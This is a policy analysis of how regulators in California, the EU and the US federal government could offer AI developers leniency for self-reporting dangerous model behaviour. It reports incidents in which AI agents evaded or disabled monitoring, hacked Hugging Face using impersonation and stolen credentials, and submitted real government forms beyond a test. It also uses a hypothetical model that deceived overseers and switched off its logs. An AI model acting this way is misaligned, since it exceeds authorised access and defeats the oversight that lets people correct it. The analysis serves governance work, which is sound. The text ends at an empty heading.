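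It is early to expect a leniency policy for model providers. The Commission had been able to fine cartels for 34 years before it published its first leniency notice, and it has been able to fine model providers for four months. But it need not settle how to calculate fines first, since the 1996 notice came out about 18 months before the guidelines on calculating cartel fines. Drafting need not take long either, as the Commission published a draft of that notice in December 1995 and the final version the following July.

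The Commission could take a smaller step sooner by issuing informal guidance when it announces a decision. It did this in the Guess case with a fact sheet for other companies willing to cooperate, according to Slaughter and May's *Guess decision prompts European Commission to issue informal guidance on cooperation*. If it ever fines OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents they reported in 2026, it could state how much it reduced the fine for the report and why. Under *Dansk Rørindustri*, that would not oblige it to give the next developer the same reduction, but that developer would at least have a figure to start from.

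## California's attorney general under SB 53

Under SB 53, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek at most $1 million per violation, so a promise to waive that penalty gives a developer much less reason to come forward than a waiver of the Commission's fines would. But in November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' hacking under older laws that could cost the company far more. A promise that also covered those laws would be worth more to a developer, though others can enforce them too.

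### The violations that carry a penalty

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) penalises large frontier developers for failing to produce required documents, making misleading statements, not reporting critical safety incidents, or breaching their own safety frameworks. The required documents include the safety framework, a justification for any material change to it, a transparency report for each new model, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

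Unlike Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the penalty clause does not require intent or negligence. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover breaches of the framework. A developer that breaks its framework by honest mistake therefore violates the law, and may want leniency even though it behaved fairly well.

Each developer writes its own framework, so it can limit its exposure by promising little. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Larkfield could drop its commitment to withdraw models that evade monitoring, but it would still have ignored that commitment for six weeks.

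The Act requires developers to report incidents only for models above its computing threshold. If a model below that threshold behaves dangerously, the Act merely encourages its developer to report, and the attorney general has no penalty to waive.

Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed. Both changes weaken any future offer of leniency, because developers face a smaller penalty and their violations are harder to discover.

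### What a waiver would be worth

Suppose a developer has committed one violation, faces the maximum $1 million penalty, and has a one-in-five chance of discovery. Its expected penalty if it stays silent is $200,000, so it saves only that much if the attorney general waives the penalty in return for disclosure. By the earlier formula, with no extra penalty for concealment, immunity makes disclosure worthwhile only if the developer's collateral exposure is below $250,000, and one serious lawsuit could easily cost more. With the original $10 million maximum, the threshold would have been $2.5 million.

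These figures depend on how a court counts violations, which the Act does not specify. Larkfield used its deceptive model for six weeks in breach of its framework. A court might count this as one violation, or as a new one each week or each day.

| How the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty | Expected cost of silence | Immunity works if collateral exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
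| One continuing breach | 1 | $1 million | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| One breach per week | 6 | $6 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| One breach per day | 42 | $42 million | $8.4 million | $10.5 million |

The most natural reading of the Act is that a long breach counts as one violation. The Act does not mention daily penalties, and it scales the amount to the severity of the violation, so a court can punish a long breach more heavily without counting it more than once. Different kinds of misconduct should still count separately. If Larkfield also failed to file a required incident report and falsely told the public that it was following its framework, it would face up to $3 million. Developers could value an offer of leniency more easily if the attorney general announced how he would count violations.

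SB 53 sets no deadline for suing, but a court may well apply section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, which generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty. If the year runs from the violation rather than from its discovery, Larkfield could keep quiet until the following summer and owe no penalty for breaking its framework. The Commission has five years to act, which makes waiting much riskier for a developer.

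### Who sees a developer's report

The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, and either the office or the attorney general may share them with other state bodies and the federal government. The Act does not mention foreign governments or local prosecutors, so neither the Commission nor a district attorney has an obvious way to obtain the reports. A federal agency that received a report would not have to honour any promise the attorney general had made.

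The exemption from public-records requests also covers employees' reports and developers' assessments of risk from using their models internally. But if Larkfield wrote to the attorney general admitting only that it had broken its framework, SB 53's exemption would not cover the letter, though California's general exemption for the attorney general's investigation files probably would. Neither exemption by itself prevents a court from ordering Larkfield to produce the letter in a lawsuit.

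SB 53 also lets the attorney general use a report against the developer that filed it, and contains nothing like the Commission's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Act gives more protection to the quarterly summaries of internal risk. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause on sending reports to other bodies does not mention them. A developer worried about penalties might therefore prefer to describe a dangerous model in a summary, but would still have to report any critical safety incident separately.

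From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymised, aggregated report on incidents, and the attorney general must produce a similar one on employees' disclosures. Neither report has to cover whether developers that came forward were treated leniently. An attorney general who wanted a reputation for keeping promises of leniency would have to publish those outcomes separately.

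### Whether the attorney general can forgive

SB 53 has no discount for self-reporting, but the attorney general can still grant immunity. A court can impose the penalty only in a suit that he brings, so he can waive it by not suing or settle for a smaller sum. If the case goes to trial, however, the judge sets the amount and may give little weight to a discount that the attorney general promised.

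California's False Claims Act shows how lawmakers could write a discount into SB 53. It punishes companies that cheat the state or local governments out of money, and a company that breaks it ordinarily owes three times the loss plus a civil penalty for each violation. Under section 12651 of the Government Code, a court may reduce this to twice the loss, with no civil penalty, if the company:

- gave investigators everything it knew within 30 days of first obtaining the information;
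- cooperated fully;
- came forward before any case had begun, and without knowing of an investigation.

The discount is a modest one-third. On a loss of $10 million, a company that disclosed would owe $20 million rather than $30 million, before civil penalties. Even if disclosure exposed the company to no other liability, it would save money only if the chance of discovery otherwise exceeded two-thirds. The False Claims Act makes discovery more likely by letting whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. SB 53 protects employees who report violations but does not pay them.

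The 30-day limit would also exclude Larkfield, whose engineers discovered the deception in March and whose managers did not consider disclosing it until June. A similar clause in SB 53 would need a second, smaller discount for late disclosure. The clause should also require the court to reduce the penalty, because under the False Claims Act a judge can refuse a reduction even to a company that meets every condition.

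### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own safety framework. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no public case under SB 53 appears to have followed.

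A developer that thinks its framework allowed a release sees nothing to confess, so leniency would not have helped much with GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation shows that outsiders can sometimes spot a possible breach when a developer releases a model. They could not have done so with Larkfield's model, which never left the company. The attorney general may also be getting better at finding violations. Bonta said in February that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

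KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion in July. That may be right, but the article omits the Act's deception category, the only reporting category that could plausibly apply.

California Attorney General Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It does not cite SB 53.

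Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and ignoring its own internal policies, allegations that resemble violations of SB 53. But SB 53 would let him seek only a capped penalty, and only if the statements concerned catastrophic risk or the published framework. Under the older laws, he can ask a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from risky practices, as Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) explains.

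The Unfair Competition Law may also cover the model's behaviour itself. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that summarises the complaint, lists the agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials among OpenAI's alleged deceptive acts. If a court accepts this claim, a developer could have a violation to confess even when it followed its framework and filed every report, and leniency would be more valuable to developers.

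### What the older law could cost

Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to a commentary by the Digital Compliance Bureau, a compliance company, titled *California v. OpenAI*. The two named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company. The total again depends on what counts as one violation. The first three numbers in the table come from published accounts of the incidents, including Lecher's *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). The last number is invented.

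| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent involved in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each automated action in that attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| Each Californian who received a misleading statement about safety | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

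California courts have counted violations in several ways. In a 1973 case against Jayhill, a company that sold encyclopaedias door to door, the state's Supreme Court counted the people who had heard the misrepresentations. In a case against the online retailer Overstock, a trial court counted days and set a penalty of about $6.8 million, which an appeal court upheld in 2017. Judges can also set far less than $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI is unlikely to owe billions. But a developer cannot rule out a penalty many times larger than any under SB 53.

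If Larkfield told 100,000 customers that it withdrew any model that evaded monitoring, it could face up to $250 million in penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. At a one-in-five chance of discovery, immunity from those penalties would be worth $50 million, compared with $200,000 for immunity from the penalty for one violation of SB 53. A promise of leniency limited to SB 53 would therefore leave Larkfield exposed to most of the penalties the attorney general could seek.

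### How Bonta treated what OpenAI disclosed

The suit gives developers some reason to fear disclosing problems. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta put the number in a public complaint. He also cited OpenAI's own October report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Larkfield's model did something very similar, and Larkfield's managers would notice that OpenAI's report had become evidence in a lawsuit.

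But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports this as an accusation of repeated obstruction. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge every major laboratory faces.

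If Bonta is right, OpenAI incriminated itself with a disclosure that was too incomplete to earn credit for cooperation. No court has tested his account, and he is not known to have offered OpenAI any terms for a full disclosure. His complaint would be more useful to other developers if he also announced what full cooperation would have earned OpenAI.

### Whether other California prosecutors could sue

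The more the Unfair Competition Law matters, the less the attorney general can promise alone. District attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can also seek its penalties. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court allowed a district attorney to pursue violations across the whole state, not only those in his own county. (Private plaintiffs can seek court orders under the same law. Four nonprofits sued five AI companies four days before Bonta's suit, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).)

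A local prosecutor could probably base such a suit on a breach of SB 53. California courts let plaintiffs treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice, sometimes even when they could not enforce that statute directly. San Francisco's city attorney could therefore argue that Larkfield acted unlawfully by breaking its framework. At one violation per day, the maximum penalty for the six weeks would be only $105,000, but the city attorney could add claims about misleading statements, as Bonta has done.

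Larkfield would reply that lawmakers wanted a single enforcer, since SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for its penalty. The city attorney has the better argument. The restriction applies to "a civil penalty described in this section", and the Unfair Competition Law has its own penalty. SB 53 also states that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but a city attorney who sues under state law is not enforcing a local rule. No court appears to have decided the point.

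The attorney general could reduce this risk by asking the relevant local prosecutors to sign the same agreement. The state constitution gives him authority to supervise district attorneys, which might help him persuade them, but it does not expressly give him the same authority over city attorneys. However, each extra signatory would learn about the violation before the developer had full protection.

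### What would bind the next attorney general

Bonta could publish a leniency policy without new legislation, but it would be informal because SB 53 gives him no power to make regulations. An earlier version of the bill would have let him adjust the definition of a developer, but lawmakers removed that provision.

The attorney general is elected to a four-year term, and a successor could drop the policy. A developer that had already confessed might argue that the state must honour it. California courts sometimes accept this argument against public bodies, but they are reluctant to do so where it would defeat an important public policy, and a judge might well decide that punishing unsafe AI development is such a policy. The developer would have less protection than a provider relying on a published notice from the Commission, which the Commission must follow under *Dansk Rørindustri* unless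 it can justify an exception.

A signed settlement is much safer. If it releases the state's claims, a later attorney general cannot revive them merely because they dislike the terms. A court judgment approving the settlement is safer still. The attorney general and local prosecutors both sue on behalf of the People of the State of California, so a judgment in a case brought by one would probably stop the others from seeking the same penalties.

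Settlements and judgments come too late to help Larkfield, which would have to reveal the violation before it could negotiate. The attorney general might solve this by publishing a standard agreement that any developer could accept by making a full disclosure. The agreement would state a maximum payment covering both SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law. A later attorney general could withdraw the offer, but a developer that had already accepted it could claim the protection of a contract. Such an agreement has not been tested in court, and it would not bind local prosecutors who had not signed it. An amendment to SB 53 could solve both problems if lawmakers also barred local prosecutors from suing over violations that the attorney general had forgiven.

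OpenAI has a binding agreement with Bonta. He approved its restructuring in 2025 in return for commitments that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico's reporting. Bonta can presumably enforce these commitments without proving a violation of SB 53, so he could also offer OpenAI leniency for breaching them. He has no equivalent leverage over the other developers.

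Bonta still sued OpenAI a year after the agreement, and the political argument about the restructuring continues. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 organisations urged him to revisit the deal because of evidence from a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). A developer that received leniency could face similar campaigns, so it would need a written release that covers the violation it disclosed and allows the attorney general to reopen the case only if the developer lied.

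## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no penalty to reduce

CAISI cannot punish a developer, so it fails the first of the four tests of a credible promise. But a body without penalties can still be part of a leniency scheme. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. They do this because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has promised to waive its penalties for pilots who report.

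### What CAISI is allowed to do

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, before its three agreements of May 2026. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The May agreements also cover research and the testing of models after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST says that testing can take place in classified settings.

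Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can refuse to sign or can show CAISI one model and withhold another. CAISI could not have demanded the logs of Larkfield's coding model, or even have known to ask for them.

The centre's powers do not appear to have grown since May. Executive Order 14409, the president's June order on AI security, gave federal agencies deadlines for tasks such as protecting their own networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order did not make CAISI a regulator. A developer also could not safely rely on an informal assurance from the centre's head, because that person may soon be replaced. Chris Fall was the newly appointed director in May, but the centre had no permanent leader by November.

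### A duty to report with no stated penalty

In October the White House began telling developers that they had to report incidents, after Anthropic disclosed some of its own. During a test, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to practise on a copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none.

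Anthropic reported this to the State Department and to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. The task force's leaders responded with a public statement describing the use of government systems as "unauthorized and fraudulent". They told all developers to report incidents immediately and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, and said that reporting was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the statement did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to report.

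Its legal basis is also weak. The leaders referred to an agreement with the leading developers, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but breaking a moral obligation carries no fine that anyone could waive.

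CAISI may not even receive the reports. At its 15 October meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a reporting system. The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules.

CAISI's main contribution so far is a good definition of what to report. On 16 October, it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, the ninth headed "Notify Government". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition applies whether the model was in development,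 under test or in use, and whether or not anyone outside the company was affected. The document also defines near misses.

This definition fits dangerous model behaviour much better than the European or Californian ones do. Under it, Larkfield would have had a control incident on the day its model switched off the logs, even if no one could show physical harm or an increase in catastrophic risk. But the practice is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule and faces no penalty for withholding what officials need to know.

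### What CAISI can offer instead of leniency

CAISI can offer technical help. Its staff have tested models from several companies, so they may be able to tell a developer whether a failure is unique to its own model. They can also warn the NSA or CISA if a model has found a serious weakness in widely used software. Either kind of help could reduce the harm from an incident and therefore the developer's collateral exposure. A developer that can't resolve a problem alone might value this help more than a small reduction in a fine.

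CAISI can also offer some confidentiality. NIST does not appear to have published the agreements, so their exact terms are unknown. Federal laboratories commonly work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, and the statute governing these forbids the government from disclosing a company's trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained from it. The Freedom of Information Act has a similar exemption, and a federal employee who reveals trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

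These rules have several gaps:

- They protect business information. A model's design clearly qualifies, but a company's failure to follow its own safety rules may not.
- They mainly stop disclosure to the public. Another federal agency may still obtain the information, and the freedom of information exemptions do not allow the government to withhold anything from Congress.
- A court can order the developer to produce its own copy of whatever it told CAISI. If it gave CAISI its lawyers' findings, most federal courts would hold that it had also lost the right to withhold them from people suing it.

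Speaking to CAISI also carries a legal risk, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a federal crime. Larkfield could avoid that risk by saying nothing, or by telling CAISI everything and hoping the information went no further. It could be prosecuted if it gave CAISI a more favourable account that it knew was false on a material point.

### How pilots report to NASA

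On 1 December 1974, an airliner crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976, and the FAA pays for most of it.

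A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member fills in a form describing what happened. The form has a detachable strip for their name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and send it back, keeping no copy. They remove identifying details, add selected reports to a public database, and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to the responsible authorities without anonymising them.

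An FAA regulation bars the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. If the agency learns of a violation some other way, it can still investigate and record the violation. But under a published policy, it will not fine pilots or suspend their licences if they meet certain conditions. The table applies those conditions to Larkfield.

| The FAA's condition | Whether Larkfield would meet it in June |
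|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate | No. The managers chose to keep using the model. |
| It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence | Perhaps, if the model harmed nobody. |
| The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years | Yes, assuming a clean record. |
| The person can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it | No. The engineers found the deception in March. |

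The returned strip is proof that the pilot met the last condition. The pilot can keep it and show it only if the FAA pursues the violation.

Courts have read the first condition strictly. In 1979 an airline captain landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming and reported it to NASA, but the FAA suspended his licence anyway. A federal appeals court upheld the suspension in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982). The judges explained that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if they never meant it to fall. By that standard, a developer that tests a model's hacking skills without checking whether the test is connected to the internet has arguably not acted inadvertently either. A waiver on the FAA's terms might therefore exclude much of the carelessness officials most want to hear about.

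NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The system has known weaknesses. Reporting is voluntary, so NASA warns that the number of reports about a hazard does not show how common it is. NASA does not verify the reports, and it cannot question the reporter further once it has returned the strip. Some pilots file the form as insurance after any small deviation from their assigned altitude, so analysts must read many reports that contain little new information. Critics also complain that careless pilots escape punishment, although the FAA still records the violation, which rules out another waiver for five years.

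The waiver is for individuals. Airlines have a separate programme, which is closer to what an AI developer would need. If an airline reports its own violation before the FAA discovers it, the agency generally sends a letter instead of seeking a fine. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though Southwest kept flying the aircraft for several days. Two of the agency's inspectors later exposed this, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. An authority that forgave Larkfield while the deceptive model was still running would make the same mistake.

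### Why secrecy makes a small discount go further

Under ordinary leniency, a developer that discloses a violation is certain to bear its collateral exposure. A pilot who reports to NASA usually bears none, because neither the FAA nor the public learns who filed the report. The pilot is exposed only if the violation comes to light some other way, and by then has the waiver. In the notation used earlier, the expected loss is p((1 − r)F + L) with disclosure and p(F + L + S) with silence. If secrecy is perfect, any discount makes the expected loss from disclosure smaller. This may explain why a waiver with so many exceptions attracts so many reports.

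For AI developers, the main danger would be a leak. The original example, restated in dollars and with an invented federal regulator, has a $900 million penalty, $300 million in collateral exposure and a one-in-five chance of discovery, so the expected cost of staying silent is $240 million. The table shows the expected cost of a confidential report, assuming a leak is independent of other ways the violation might come out.

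| Chance that the report leaks | Cost with immunity ($ million) | Cost without immunity ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 240 |
| 25% | 120 | 480 |
| 50% | 180 | 720 |
| 75% | 240 | 960 |
| 100% | 300 | 1,200 |

With immunity, the developer gains from reporting if the chance of a leak is below 75 percent. Without immunity, it gains nothing from reporting even if secrecy is perfect, and any risk of a leak makes silence the better choice. A developer that reports a violation to CAISI today is in the position shown in the last column, except that other authorities would impose any penalties.

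### What CAISI would need to play NASA's part

CAISI would need a partner agency that can waive penalties, as the FAA does for people who report safety incidents to NASA. No federal agency has that role for frontier AI, though the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department can apply their general powers to developers.

The promise would also have to bind the partner. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's blog, reports that in November the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that report serious incidents. If this is accurate, it is the nearest thing to a federal offer of leniency for AI developers. The article is weak evidence, since it dates the meeting to both a Thursday and 14 November, a Saturday. The recommendation would protect a developer only if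 an agency adopted it, and no agency is known to have done so. Even then, if the limit applied only to enforcement during the 12 months, an agency could wait until they ended and then punish a company for what it had disclosed.

Anonymity is the hardest part of NASA's system to copy. The FAA has licensed hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report of a missed altitude near a large airport could have come from almost any of them. CAISI had agreements with five developers in May. If it circulated a warning about a coding model that had switched off its own logs, the other four developers and any regulator who read it would probably work out whose model it was. CAISI could remove more detail, but other developers would need the technical detail to look for the same flaw.

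Congress could protect reports that aren't anonymous by limiting how anyone may use them, as it did in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. That law generally bars federal, state and local governments from regulating a company on the basis of information they obtained solely from its report to CISA. Courts may not admit the report itself as evidence. These protections go well beyond the FAA's waiver, which binds only the FAA. But the law mainly protects victims of attacks, and Congress may be less generous to a company whose own model carried one out.

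### What bills in Congress would supply

Several bills would create the missing federal penalties. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, would write CAISI into law and require frontier developers to report accidents to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Each violation would carry a $1 million penalty. CAISI would also license the auditors who look for critical safety incidents, a role that would make it less neutral than NASA.

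Immunity from a $1 million penalty would do little to encourage voluntary reports. A developer with $300 million in collateral exposure and a one-in-five chance of discovery would gain by reporting only if the chance of a leak were below about one in 1,200.

Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report incidents, and would override state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. Overriding state law could make a federal promise of leniency more valuable, because fewer other governments could punish a developer for what it disclosed.

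Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before releasing it, and those that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST would develop the tests that determine which models the law covers. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. Larkfield never released its coding model, so a penalty tied to release would not apply.

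The bill that Warner and Senator Brian Schatz put forward in September 2026 would come closer to giving CAISI a partner like the FAA, because it combines an AI Safety Board with daily penalties. Neither it nor the other bills are known to offer a discount for self-reporting. The board could add one itself only if the final law gave it discretion over penalties.

Daily penalties can encourage late reports even without a discount, if they stop on the day the developer reports. Suppose a developer owes $100,000 for each day that it fails to report an incident, and reporting would expose it to no other liability. A report after 90 days would cost it $9 million. If it stayed silent and had a one-in-five chance of being caught after two years, its expected penalty would be $14.6 million. It would therefore do better to report, and to do so soon, because each day of delay would add to the penalty.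 After 146 days, the accumulated penalty would equal the expected penalty for staying silent, and from then on only a discount would give the developer a financial reason to report.

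## Other enforcers and private lawsuits that a promise would not bind

When one authority grants a developer leniency, other enforcers and private plaintiffs can still act on what the developer disclosed. Under the earlier formula, if concealment carries no extra penalty, disclosure benefits a developer only if leniency removes a share of its total exposure larger than its chance of escaping discovery. A developer with a one-in-five chance of discovery therefore needs relief from more than 80 percent of what it might owe to all enforcers and plaintiffs combined.

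### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency also planned to make executives testify. The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

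The FTC pursues unfair or deceptive practices, so its investigators compare what a company told customers with what it knew. Larkfield's published commitment to withdraw any model that evades monitoring would be an obvious place to start. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it seeks an order, which commonly lasts 20 years. Each breach of that order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. The FTC can sometimes also obtain refunds for customers, although the Supreme Court narrowed that power in 2021. A developer would therefore mainly want the FTC to promise not to seek an order. The agency can close an investigation or settle it, but it has not announced any leniency for AI developers.

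California could pass a developer's incident report directly to the FTC, because SB 53 lets the state share these reports with the federal government. The EU AI Act is more restrictive and lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that keeps it confidential. Neither route matters much, since the FTC can demand the developer's own copy of the report and use it as evidence. The demands the FTC issued in October were probably broad enough to cover any such report.

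Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, so a developer that reports an incident to the task force is reporting to the head of an agency that is already investigating the industry. Developers can hardly expect the task force to keep their reports confidential. Its full statement, which Curi and colleagues reproduce, demands "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public" from Anthropic and warns every company against late notification.

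### The Justice Department and computer crime

The main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, require someone to access a computer intentionally or knowingly without authorisation, so they fit a developer badly when its model acted alone. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts think prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, because nothing suggests that the companies designed their models to break into other networks. Johnson (2026) describes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* a wider debate over whether to use this law, the FTC's powers or new legislation.

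Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker the comparison of a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison fits a civil negligence claim better than a crime that requires intent. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if managers learned that a model was attacking outsiders and let it continue. An example would be if Larkfield's coding model had also broken into a supplier's server during the six weeks, and the managers had known and kept using it.

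Larkfield could then look to a published promise of leniency. On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice released its first self-disclosure policy for corporate crime across the whole department. A company that qualifies receives a declination, meaning that prosecutors bring no charges, and it pays no fine and has no outside monitor, as Davis Polk explains. Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ increases certainty for companies disclosing wrongdoing* (2026) sets out the conditions:

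- The company voluntarily reports its misconduct to the department.
- It cooperates fully with the investigation.
- It repairs the damage and its own failings in good time.
- The case has no aggravating circumstances, such as egregious or pervasive misconduct, severe harm or repeat offending, or prosecutors recommend a declination despite them.

Larkfield would still have to compensate the supplier and give up any profit from the misconduct. These payments are often much larger than the reduced fines that other companies pay under the policy, according to JD Supra's *Closing the gap*. The fourth condition makes the promise least certain in the worst cases. If a model's intrusion shut down a hospital, the developer could not know beforehand whether prosecutors would overlook the harm.

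A company that narrowly misses a declination may still receive some leniency. The new policy is largely based on the Department of Justice's May 2025 policy for its Criminal Division. Under that earlier policy, a company that reported in good faith but did not meet the definition of voluntary disclosure would normally receive a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years.

A developer that reports to the EU or California could lose its chance of a declination, a Justice Department decision not to prosecute. McCullough, Moss and Moore (2026) write in *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity* that reports to regulators or state governments "generally do not qualify" as voluntary self-disclosure, although prosecutors may credit those made in good faith. According to National Law Review, prosecutors decide this case by case. Meanwhile, they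 could subpoena the report and use it. Larkfield should therefore tell the Justice Department no later than it tells anyone else.

The policy also excludes disclosures that a company already had a duty to make to the Justice Department. The White House's demand for incident reports probably does not create such a duty, because its legal basis is weak and it does not specify the department as the recipient. A careful lawyer would still ask prosecutors to confirm this in writing before Larkfield disclosed anything.

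If an employee complains internally and also goes to the department, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days of the internal complaint. If Larkfield's engineers had complained on 15 April about the intrusion, the company would have had until 13 August to report it. But full cooperation includes identifying the people responsible, so the managers who decide whether to report would have to hand over evidence against themselves.

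A declination covers only federal crimes. It would not stop the FTC or the European Commission from taking action, or the supplier from suing. Unauthorised access is also a crime in California, where a district attorney could bring a separate charge.

### New York and Illinois

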